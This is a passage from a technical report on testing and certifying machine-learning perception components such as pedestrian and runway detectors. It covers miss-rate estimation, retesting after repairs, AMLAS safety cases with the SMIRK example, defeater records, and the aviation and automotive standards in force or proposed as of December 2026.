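Moss and colleagues emphasise that the result for the runway detector depends on the simulator and the assumed frequencies. The result also covers only two conditions. Weather, time of day and airport could matter too, but each added condition makes it harder to fit a reliable model with a thousand tests.

The most recent of the three methods uses strata that an engineer can read. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations such as "rainy, night" and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. With their default settings, the estimate for a situation is:

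success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (tests + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (tests + 2)

A situation with no tests starts with a success rate of 50 percent and an uncertainty of 1. If the system assigns probabilities to several possible situations, it divides each test result among them in proportion. For example, if it gives rain a probability of 80 percent and dry weather 20 percent, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures for rain and 0.2 to those for dry weather. The method then weights each situation by its estimated frequency.

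Herd and colleagues tested it on a detector trained on BDD100K, a large set of American driving images. These are some of the results for people in the images:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
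| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The weighted overall rate was also 65.3 percent, almost inevitably, because the frequencies came from the same images as the misses. The method is useful because it shows the result for fog separately and lets a team substitute the frequencies of another place. It also gave 21 times as much uncertainty about the overall rate as pooling did, because it accounts for situations with few tests and for uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

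The default starting point is sensibly cautious for a safety claim. The method would assign half the invented detector's allowance to an untested stratum with 0.1 percent of encounters, and 30 tests without a miss would reduce this to about 3 percent of the allowance. But the method treats every person in an image as an independent trial with a fixed chance of detection within a situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that misses may cluster, for instance among people in dark clothing at night, which would make the estimated uncertainty too small.

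Of the three, only Bayesian safety validation calculates an operational failure rate from tests chosen by a search for failures. But it needs a simulator that reproduces every condition that matters, and the invented team's simulator barely predicted the track results. CUBICS suits that team better because it can combine recordings with track tests, although Herd and colleagues did not try it on constructed tests. The team would have to include the 40 wheelchair runs when counting successes and failures but exclude them when estimating how often each condition occurs. Otherwise the method would overestimate how often wheelchair users appear at night in rain.

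### What to do after a failure

Once the team has checked that a failed test is valid, it can work through these steps:

1. Find the cause, using comparison cases like the three described earlier for test 7. Suppose they show that the combination of a wheelchair user, night and rain is the problem.
2. Search for related cases. People on mobility scooters or crouching beside a car are also low down, and spray from a lorry blurs light much as rain does. The team tests these and looks for similar scenes in its recordings.
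3. Estimate how often the whole group of cases occurs and how badly each could end.
4. Retrain the detector, restrict its use, or do both.
5. Verify the change with fresh tests.

The second step matters because the failed test is only one example of the weakness. Retraining the detector on wheelchair users alone may leave the same fault in place for mobility scooters.

Restricting use is often faster than retraining. With the braking figures assumed earlier, a car travelling on a wet road needs 11.1 metres to stop at 30 km/h and 26.2 metres at 50 km/h. If the car limits its speed to 30 km/h on rainy nights, a report at 20 metres is early enough. The restriction only works when the car detects rain, so the rain sensor needs tests too.

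Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe both options for the runway detector. Their example requires a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 per approach, far below the estimated 0.58 percent. One remedy is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. Another is to improve the network in the regions where it fails. (The comparison with the target is loose, since the estimate is for single simulated images and an approach produces many images. The paper also reports the 0.58 percent after 33 rounds and with different assumed frequencies, whereas Moss and colleagues report it after 333.)

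### Why a failed test loses its independence

If developers repair the detector by adding the failed scene to its training data, a later pass on that scene does not show whether the detector has learned to handle wheelchair users in rain or has only memorised one wheelchair on one street. A close variation, such as the next frame of the same video, has the same problem.

Even a test that nobody trains on can lose its independence, if a team repeats it on new versions and keeps one that passed by luck. The earlier detector is late in 10 percent of runs, so it passes a 20-run test 12 percent of the time. If the team retrains it ten times without improving it and repeats the test each time, the chance that at least one version passes is 73 percent, assuming the results are independent.

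Durand and colleagues deal with this by having a separate certification team hold the final test set. Developers submit a model and receive the results, but never see the images. If the model fails, the certification team may describe the failures in general terms, such as "distant runways at steep angles", without handing over the examples. Even a general description gives away some information, so a team that submits many versions will probably need a new test set eventually.

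The example set contains 3,488 real images from nine flights, and no landing has images in both the training and the certification set. However, the developers deliberately train on every runway where the aircraft is expected to operate. That is reasonable for a cargo airline with a fixed list of airports, but the results apply only to those runways. The maker of a pedestrian detector can't list every pedestrian the detector will encounter, so its final tests need people and streets that are not in the training data.

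Failed tests are still worth keeping after they enter the training data, because the team can run them on every later version to check that an old fault has not returned. The team should record them separately from the fresh tests and leave them out of any estimate of the miss rate.

### Retesting a changed model

In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and limit their retesting to those. Retraining can change every parameter in a network, so a detector retrained to recognise wheelchair users in rain may become worse at recognising adults in daylight. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that confidence gained from testing earlier versions declines as more versions follow, and suggests that developers may have to run a minimal set of tests after every update.

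For the invented detector, this set would include the earlier failures, the 24 coverage tests and the negation tests. The team should also run the old and new versions on the same held-out encounters and compare the results for each encounter. Suppose misses fall from 16 to 12 in 20,000 because the new version corrects nine misses and introduces five. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42 percent of the time, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement. The team should investigate the five new misses regardless of the total.

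The repaired stratum needs fresh tests, and the number depends on what the team wants to claim. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5 percent of wheelchair users at night in rain, the team needs 59 independent encounters without a miss, or 93 with one miss. If such encounters make up 0.02 percent of all encounters, a 5 percent miss rate among them would contribute only 0.01 missed encounters per 1,000 overall.

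A new claim about the overall rate also needs a random sample that was not used in development. Such samples are expensive, so the team should save them for versions that have passed everything else. The team should also run the final tests on the version that will go into the car, as Durand and colleagues do after converting their network for the aircraft's computer.

Old results should not simply accumulate across versions. CUBICS gives all past evidence equal weight, and Herd and colleagues recognise that this could make its estimates overconfident if performance changes. If a team carried 19,900 old results over to a retrained detector, the old results would far outnumber the first few hundred new ones, and a serious decline could go unnoticed for months.

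Some changes are simple enough for old results to remain valid. If the team only lowers the confidence threshold, the detector still reports everything it reported before, plus some less certain detections. It will still report a pedestrian in time if it did so before, unless later software handles the additional boxes badly. But the team has to rerun all the negation tests, because a photograph on a bus shelter that used to fall just below the threshold may now make the car brake.

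## Building the coverage argument in a safety case

The hypothetical team now has coverage figures, test results, a record of repairs and an estimated miss rate. A certifier cannot tell from these alone whether the detector is safe enough, so the team has to write down the reasoning that connects them.

*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual form of the argument. It starts with a claim about the system in a stated context. A strategy then breaks the claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly.

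Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a shape for each kind of element.

| Element | Shape | Example for the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | The detector reports wheelchair users in time at night in rain |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Towns, speeds up to 50 km/h |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about each hazard |
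| Evidence | Circle | Results of the track runs |
| Assumption or justification | Oval marked A or J | A car on a wet road decelerates at 5 m/s² |

An arrow with a solid head points from a claim to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head points to the claim's context. A diamond under a claim means that its support is unfinished. Teams often start from a pattern, a ready-made argument with blanks to fill in.

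### Why each piece of evidence needs its own argument

The track runs support the claim about wheelchair users only if the dummy looks enough like a person, the sprinklers resemble rain and the distance measurements are right. Arguing for all of these conditions in the main tree would make it unreadable. GSN therefore has a small black square, called an assurance claim point, which links an item in the tree to a separate argument for trusting it. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues put six of these points in their argument for a learned model. They cover the description of the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results.

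The miss-rate calculations assume that the test data are unseen, representative and correctly labelled, and Jöckel and colleagues give each assumption its own sub-claim. In their labelling example, software picks out traffic-sign images whose labels look wrong, and people check and correct them. This does not show how many wrong labels remain, so Jöckel and colleagues treat estimating that number as a separate task. The invented team could estimate it by having two people relabel a random sample.

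### The verification stage of AMLAS

The best-known method for building such an argument for a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and an argument pattern to fill in with that evidence.

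The verification stage starts with the trained model, its safety requirements, the verification data and a blank argument pattern. The verification team first tests the model against the requirements, and may also try to prove some properties mathematically. It records the results and a justification of the data, then uses these records to complete the pattern.

Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames recorded within 80 metres of it. Developers translate this and two related requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard detection measure, which the model must reach throughout stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. The verification team adds images from the extremes of these ranges and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The team then thickens the fog until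 the score falls below 0.90 and checks whether fog that thick occurs in normal operation.

To claim that the model meets a requirement on the basis of tests, the team must support four sub-claims:

- Verification was independent of development.
- The test results meet the requirement.
- The test data is sufficient to verify what the requirement is for, in the conditions of use.
- The test platform represents the one in the finished system.

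Constructed tests matter most for the third sub-claim. Under AMLAS, verification data does not have to be balanced or complete, as training data does. Paterson and colleagues want it to contain a disproportionate number of realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. This is good for finding faults, but the score on such data is not a miss rate. A team that wants to claim a miss rate should split this part of the argument in two, using a random sample to support the rate and constructed tests to support claims about particular hazards.

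In the process that Picardi and colleagues describe, a separate assurance team gathers its own verification data, looks for rare and difficult cases, and shares nothing with the developers until they have a final model. The team also independently translates the requirements into testable form, which can expose an ambiguity that the developers resolved without noticing. But both teams start from the same system safety requirements. AMLAS explicitly assumes that earlier safety work identified these correctly, so if nobody thought of people crossing away from a crosswalk, both teams could leave them out.

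### SMIRK, a complete example from 2022

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes the first complete use of AMLAS by people outside York, as far as its authors knew. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network then rejects anything that looks unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The simulated conditions are easy, with a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 items of documentation and evidence.

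The simulator supplied eight human figures. Developers trained the detector on three, tested it on two more and left the last three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. An engineering company that had not worked on the model led the verification, although it belonged to the same research consortium. These are the results on the 208,884 verification images:

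| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The verification team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of sequences, while the results use a 3 percent limit without explanation. With the filter, SMIRK meets the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit.

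The results by subset reveal a bigger problem. Each verification figure forms a subset of its own:

| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The paper discusses the child, whom the detector missed mostly beyond 80 metres, outside the required range. The misses that the filter added were all within 50 metres, and 92 percent of them involved the construction worker, whom the paper does not discuss. The pedestrian figures followed the same routes, so about a third of the close images should show him, and SMIRK missed him in roughly 9 percent of those. That is over the 7 percent limit, although the overall miss rate is 3.2 percent. The likely reason is that none of the three figures used in training wore work clothes, so the filter treated him as an anomaly.

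The team also ran 25 braking scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all of them, including four with the construction worker. Those four are weak reassurance, because the filter keeps rejecting an object after rejecting it once, so one bad frame can prevent braking altogether. Two of the 25 scenarios ended in a collision, one at almost the full 58 km/h. Both counted as passes because the car only had to start braking, not avoid the pedestrian.

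The paper acknowledges other limits. The simulated scenes contained only what a script put there, so the detector encountered very few objects other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and nobody sat or lay on the road. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what, which would make it hard for an assessor to check the reviewers' competence. But the team published its data and results in enough detail for an outsider to find the problem with the construction worker, which few commercial safety cases allow.

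### The argument for the invented detector

Suppose the invented team has retrained its detector. The new version misses 11 of 20,000 fresh random encounters, few enough to claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. It also reports the wheelchair user in time in 59 fresh track runs at night in artificial rain. The team claims that its testing is sufficient for use in towns at up to 50 km/h, and divides this claim into six sub-claims.

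| Sub-claim | The assessor's strongest challenge | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The hazards are listed | How do you know the experts missed nothing? | Records of several kinds of search, and what the latest ones found |
| Each hazard has tests | Could a bad detector pass them? | Faulty detectors that fail the tests |
| The reviews were competent and independent | Did the reviewers just approve the developers' list? | Lists they wrote before seeing it, and planted faults they found |
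| The inputs are valid | Why trust a simulator that barely predicted the track results? | New paired runs, controls and checks by people |
| Failures were resolved | Has the detector only learned the failed tests? | Fresh tests, and a log of every failure |
| The remaining uncertainty is bounded | Does the limit hold where you did not sample? | The limit recalculated for other places, and restrictions on use |

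The team already has one faulty detector, the version that failed test 7. If that version passes the current tests, somebody has made them too easy. An assessor can pick a few other hazards at random and ask the team to show that the tests for those hazards also fail a faulty detector. This takes more work than following links in a table but gives much stronger evidence.

Qualifications are weak evidence that a reviewer can find flaws in a learned model, because the field is young and few people have a long record in it. A practical trial gives better evidence. The team could give its reviewers a detector trained to rely on kerbs, without telling them about this flaw, and see whether they find it. To judge the reviewers' independence, the assessor should ask who employs them, what they had read before they started, and whether they can stop a release.

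If the corrected simulator's results still differ from the track results, the team should remove the simulated passes from the argument. The team would then have less evidence about some hazards and might have to narrow its claim, but the assessor would no longer have a reason to doubt the rest of the argument.

An assessor reviewing the failure log should first check that the team repaired and reran every test it declared invalid, because declaring a test invalid is the easiest way to dismiss a failure.

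The sixth sub-claim has little margin. With 11 misses, the upper limit is about 0.9 in 1,000. Suppose the detector still misses 4 percent of children at night in rain, who make up half a percent of encounters. In a town where these encounters are twice as common, the extra misses would add 0.2 in 1,000 and push the limit over the target. The team could respond by limiting the car to 30 km/h on rainy nights or by collecting more data from towns like that one.

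### How do you know the experts missed nothing?

A team cannot know that its test cases cover every hazardous condition, and an assessor should lose confidence in a team that claims to know this. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had used AMLAS. During deployment, the team found hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design, such as a correct positive result with a tissue map that marked too little, and had to reopen its hazard analysis.

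The team therefore cannot defend a claim that the list is complete, but it can defend the narrower claim that it searched in several different ways and that the latest searches found little of importance. Three kinds of evidence are relevant to this narrower claim.

One is the rate of new findings. If the team sorts randomly recorded encounters into types, a standard estimate is:

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ encounters recorded

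With 12 such types in 10,000 encounters, the chance is 1.2 in 1,000. That exceeds the detector's total allowance for misses, although the detector may handle many of the new types well. The estimate applies only to random samples from the conditions of use. It does not apply to a series of expert workshops that produce 30, 12, 5 and then no new hazards, because the experts may have run out of ideas while some hazards remain unidentified. Before stopping, the team should try different people or different guide words.

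A second team that works separately gives another estimate, by a method called capture-recapture that biologists use to count animals:

estimated total = found by team A × found by team B ÷ found by both

If team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four remain unfound. The SMIRK project applied this method to the findings of reviewers who had inspected its requirements and data specifications separately.

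The formula assumes that the teams are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Hazards that neither team could imagine don't affect any number in the formula. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. An estimate of 20 missing hazards is a clear warning, but an estimate of zero is only mildly encouraging. The second team's findings are often more useful than the estimate. The inspection of SMIRK's requirements added one that the detector must recognise pedestrians of any size and another that it must recognise them whatever their appearance. The construction worker's results cast doubt on the appearance requirement.

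Field monitoring can reveal hazards that no expert would have thought of. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component's performance during use and can trigger a fallback, from offline monitoring, which looks for changes that make the safety requirements out of date. The spread of electric scooters would be such a change for the invented car.

Monitoring is seriously limited because a detector that misses a pedestrian does not record the miss. The team needs another source of data, such as a second sensor or a record of every time the driver brakes and the system does not. Monitoring also provides evidence only after the public has begun to bear the risk. Running the detector in ordinary cars without connecting it to the brakes avoids some of that risk, but a year without incidents would provide little evidence about a hazard that arises once in ten million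 encounters.

### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they may read ambiguous evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming these arguments, calls confirmation bias a natural concern. It describes competent outside reviewers as a good defence, but notes that they are usually involved only occasionally and mostly near the end, when changes are expensive. The published paper doesn't show whether bias explains why the SMIRK team did not discuss the construction worker, but a reviewer assigned to argue that the filter was dangerous would probably have found him within an hour.

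The manifesto's remedy is to make the search for objections, which safety engineers call defeaters, part of the safety case, and to record each one with its answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that the detector misses people under umbrellas. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as a suspicion that sprinklers produce larger drops than rain does. *Assurance 2.0* also proposes a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

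According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This standard is demanding, and the paper recommends setting priorities because safety teams have limited time.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a template for the record, with 16 criteria that they drew from 46 papers and their own experience. For the doubt about sprinklers, a shortened card might look like this:

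| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Sprinkler drops may blur headlights less than natural rain, so the track runs may be too easy |
| Who | A camera engineer outside the development team |
| When | After comparing track video with road recordings, before release |
| Where | Track runs at night in artificial rain, including test 7 |
| Why | The claim about wheelchair users depends on these runs, and a late report could be fatal |
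| How | Repeat 20 runs in natural rain; limit speed to 30 km/h on rainy nights until then; reopen the doubt if the camera or headlights change |

The last entry is the most useful, because it turns a vague worry into a test, a restriction and a condition for looking again.

It is not yet clear that writing doubts down leads to better decisions. Gohar and colleagues applied their cards to two example systems but have not yet run user studies. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for defeaters can also suffer from confirmation bias and from differences in the reviewers' expertise. A team could also fill its log with weak objections that it knows how to answer. To guard against this, people outside the team should write the first set of doubts, and the assessor should check how many of them led to a new test, a restriction or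 a narrower claim. If the team has refuted 60 doubts and changed nothing, the assessor has good reason to suspect that the search was superficial.

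## What certifiers and standards ask for in each industry

A certifier's power to require a particular test depends on the legal force of the document that specifies it. An airliner needs official approval before it carries passengers, but as of December 2026 most documents on testing its learned components are guidance or proposals. Car engineers work mainly from voluntary standards. A voluntary document can become binding if a regulator applies it to a particular project or a customer writes it into a contract.

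### European guidance for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA does not consider it definitive guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval, but the agency can apply it to an individual project through a document called a Certification Review Item.

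EASA can also issue a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a novel feature that existing rules do not cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition under the code for small aeroplanes. It requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of EASA's concept paper, from 2021. Applicants therefore have to find out which issue applies to their project.

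These are the second issue's main objectives for testing a trained model:

| Objective | What the applicant does | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| LM-09 | Measures performance | Held-out test data |
| LM-10 | Tests the model against its requirements | At least one for every requirement |
| LM-12 | Checks that disturbances such as sensor noise do not upset the output | Ordinary, edge and corner cases from the whole operational design domain |
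| LM-13 | Checks behaviour in adverse conditions | Edge and corner cases such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs |
| LM-16 | Confirms that the testing is complete | Coverage of all requirements and of all pairs of domain parameters |

Most of these tests come from requirements and knowledge of the environment, and model review plays a smaller part. EASA suggests using software to search for inputs that make the model fail, and expects applicants to analyse errors on the training data for systematic faults. But none of these objectives requires an applicant to write a test for a reviewer's suspicion, such as that the model relies on kerbs. EASA also suggests retraining the model on the adversarial inputs, after which they are no longer independent tests. The concept paper warns that changing the data or the training may invalidate the test set, in which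 case the applicant needs a new one.

The most specific coverage criterion is the one about pairs. It makes sense to read it as requiring all pairs of values, which the 16 pairwise tests cover for the invented pedestrian detector. A single test would satisfy the literal wording, because every scene has some kind of light and some kind of weather. The criterion also doesn't specify how many examples each pair needs or how finely to divide a continuous parameter. If the team adds distance as a sixth condition and divides it into ten ranges, the number of pairs rises from 101 to 261, and the team needs at least 40 tests instead of 16.

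The applicant then repeats the main tests on the version that will fly, first on the type of computer the aircraft uses and then with the component connected to its sensors and the rest of its subsystem.

A buyer of a ready-made executable model can skip most tests of the trained model, but still has to test the executable model and needs its own test data. The buyer can rely on the supplier's documents for matters such as the training record. If the documents are inadequate, the buyer has to meet the related objectives itself, which is a good reason to ask for them before signing the contract. A function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another, with new data, new labels and a new check of the operational design domain.

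### European proposals

In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and in September the agency had not yet published its replies. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each branch of aviation. Applicants do not have to comply with a proposal, but those whose aircraft will take five years to certify would be unwise to ignore one.

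EASA is also revising its concept paper. The proposed third issue, released in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds learning by trial and error, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Consultation ended on 12 August, and in early December the issue was still listed as "proposed" on the agency's website. The central testing objective, LM-10, looks stable. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, found it almost word for word in the new draft, under a different number.

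### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

The accepted standard for conventional aircraft software is known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. The US and European aviation authorities both recognise it as a way to show compliance, so a developer can follow one process for both. The standard relies partly on structural coverage of the code, which does not carry over to neural networks.

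A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is writing a counterpart for machine learning, ED-324. EUROCAE opened the draft to registered reviewers in August and September 2025. Its *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The committee missed an earlier target of June 2026. The supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to use the standard without them.

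Aircraft engineers grade a function from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's standard will cover only level C and below, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft. An applicant therefore cannot use it for a function that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B. EASA's initial policy has the same limit. The standard will also cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service.

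Under the draft, the applicant sets system-level requirements for performance and data quality, then verifies the data sets and the trained model against them. In the slides, safety in machine learning means meeting agreed performance thresholds. This is reasonable if the thresholds apply to each hazardous situation, not only to the overall rate.

### The US approach

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no detailed rules for learned components. It settles new questions project by project, in documents called issue papers. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes an early case, a neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. One of the three works at Collins. The company chose a function at level D because a wrong suggestion would do little harm. It gave the FAA a description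 of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The two sides then agreed on how this evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper.

The FAA worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry it has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and measure on the deployed system:

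- how closely the output agrees with the reference data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- how completely the data covers the valid inputs

For the invented detector, the fifth item could become the earlier requirement about moving a pedestrian slightly sideways. The list does not include tests drawn from hazards or accident reports, so an applicant who measured only these six things could still overlook people crossing away from a crosswalk.

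The FAA's most recent document on the subject is a research report with no legal force. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work from 2021 to 2024. It reviews verification methods and ways to limit harm during operation, such as monitoring a component and switching to a backup. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, so it does not give applicants a coverage target.

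### When a team can test every input

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe a case in which coverage can be complete. A collision-avoidance system takes the relative position and movement of two aircraft and advises the pilot to climb, descend or turn. The correct advice is already in a table, but the full table is too large for current aircraft computers. A Safety Net replaces it in four steps:

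1. Train small neural networks to reproduce the table.
2. Run them on every input in the table.
3. Store each input that a network gets wrong, with the right advice, in a correction table.
4. In flight, check the correction table first, and use the network only if the input is not there.

The team built this for simplified horizontal and vertical systems:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
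| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Inputs in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Inputs the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average response time on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The team trained and tested the networks on the same data, which contains every input that the guarantee covers. The test therefore has no sampling error, whereas testing a pedestrian detector on its training data would be a serious mistake. Christensen and colleagues argue that testing every input satisfies the requirements-based objective LM-10 by construction.

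The guarantee applies only to the points in the table. For example, the table has 41 bearings between −180 and 180 degrees. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and an intruder at 13 degrees triggers the advice for one at 9. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring points instead. An earlier Safety Net study used mathematical proof to cover whole regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. The sweep also does not check the table's advice, so any bad advice in the table ends up in the Safety Net.

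The memory saving is less convincing than the verification. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB needed for a real collision-avoidance table, but that table is for a much larger system. For the simplified systems, a plain list with one byte of advice per input would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than either Safety Net. They estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. A realistic horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion inputs in each part, and checking one part at 20 microseconds per input would still take less than seven hours.

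Nobody can check every possible input from a camera, because even a small image has far more possible versions than any computer could process. If a team instead described each scene with 20 numbers, such as the pedestrian's position and the strength of the rain, and allowed ten values for each, there would be 10²⁰ scenes. Checking a million per second would take about three million years, and would still miss anything the 20 numbers do not describe, such as reflective clothing. There is also no table of correct answers for photographs, so people would have to label them.

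### Road vehicles

The three most important documents for a car's detector are ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. None of them is law in itself, but a contract or national rule may require a carmaker to follow one. ISO sells its standards and offers only previews for free, while UL lets people read all of UL 4600 online for free.

Several of the methods for deriving tests in ISO 21448, published in 2022, come from ISO 26262, the automotive industry's standard for faults in electronics and software. For testing a unit of code, ISO 26262 lists analysis of requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing. ISO 21448 applies the same methods to driving functions, where the classes describe scenes and the boundaries may be the limits of a sensor. It adds sources of tests, including triggering conditions, the environment, known sensor limitations and experience from the field.

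It has no universal coverage percentage. The developer sets and justifies acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and shows that known and unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough to meet them. For the invented car, the developer would have to justify the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, based on how often encounters happen and how many misses would injure someone.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a provisional document that ISO must eventually replace or withdraw. Its most useful addition for testers is its treatment of data. A learned component has no readable code to search for classes and boundaries, so the developer looks for gaps in the data as well as in the requirements. The developer then puts the evidence into an assurance argument and has to explain why the coverage is sufficient.

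UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is organized around the safety case. It contains long lists of hazards, pitfalls and kinds of evidence that the developer must address, though many items can be left out if the developer gives a reason. The lists work like the guide words in a hazard analysis. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The standard sets no pass mark for road testing or coverage, so developers can choose suitable tests, but two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same safety case.

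### Standards and guidance for several industries

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety functions across industries. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three groups, according to whether existing safety standards are adequate, could be adequate with additional methods, or cannot provide enough assurance even then. A camera-based pedestrian detector would be hard to place in the first group, because its developers cannot write a complete specification of a pedestrian.

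The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. One part adapts the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards. Another, the draft specification mentioned earlier, allows additional tests based on an analysis of the model. The series is voluntary, but it provides for test cases from model review more clearly than EASA's objectives do.

The Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives, with their typical errors and negation tests, are voluntary guidance and free to download.

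Bureau Veritas issued rules for machine-learning systems in October 2025. It is a classification society, an organization that sets technical rules for ships and inspects ships against them. Owners who want a society's certificate generally have to follow its rules, so those rules can have more practical force than an international standard that no contract requires.

### The documents compared

| Document | Force | Status in December 2026 | Main source of tests | What counts as sufficient |
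|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance, which EASA can apply to a project | Published 2024; third issue proposed | Requirements, the operational design domain and adversarial search | All requirements and all pairs of domain parameters |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Comments closed | General specifications for AI assurance | Open until EASA adopts a final text |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Voluntary standard that authorities may later recognise | Draft | System-level requirements | Agreed performance thresholds, up to level C |
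| FAA issue papers | Agreement for a particular project | In use | Measurable characteristics of the deployed model | Whatever the applicant and the FAA agree |
| FAA research report | None | Published June 2026 | Review of existing methods | No target |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Published 2022 | Triggering conditions and adapted software methods | Remaining risk within justified criteria |
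| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, provisional specification | Published 2024 | Safety requirements and data gaps | A supported assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Published | Listed hazards and pitfalls | A safety case that survives independent assessment |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | Published 2024 | Existing safety methods, with additions for AI | No target |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Voluntary | Several parts, at different stages | Software test methods and analysis of the model | Criteria in the test plan |
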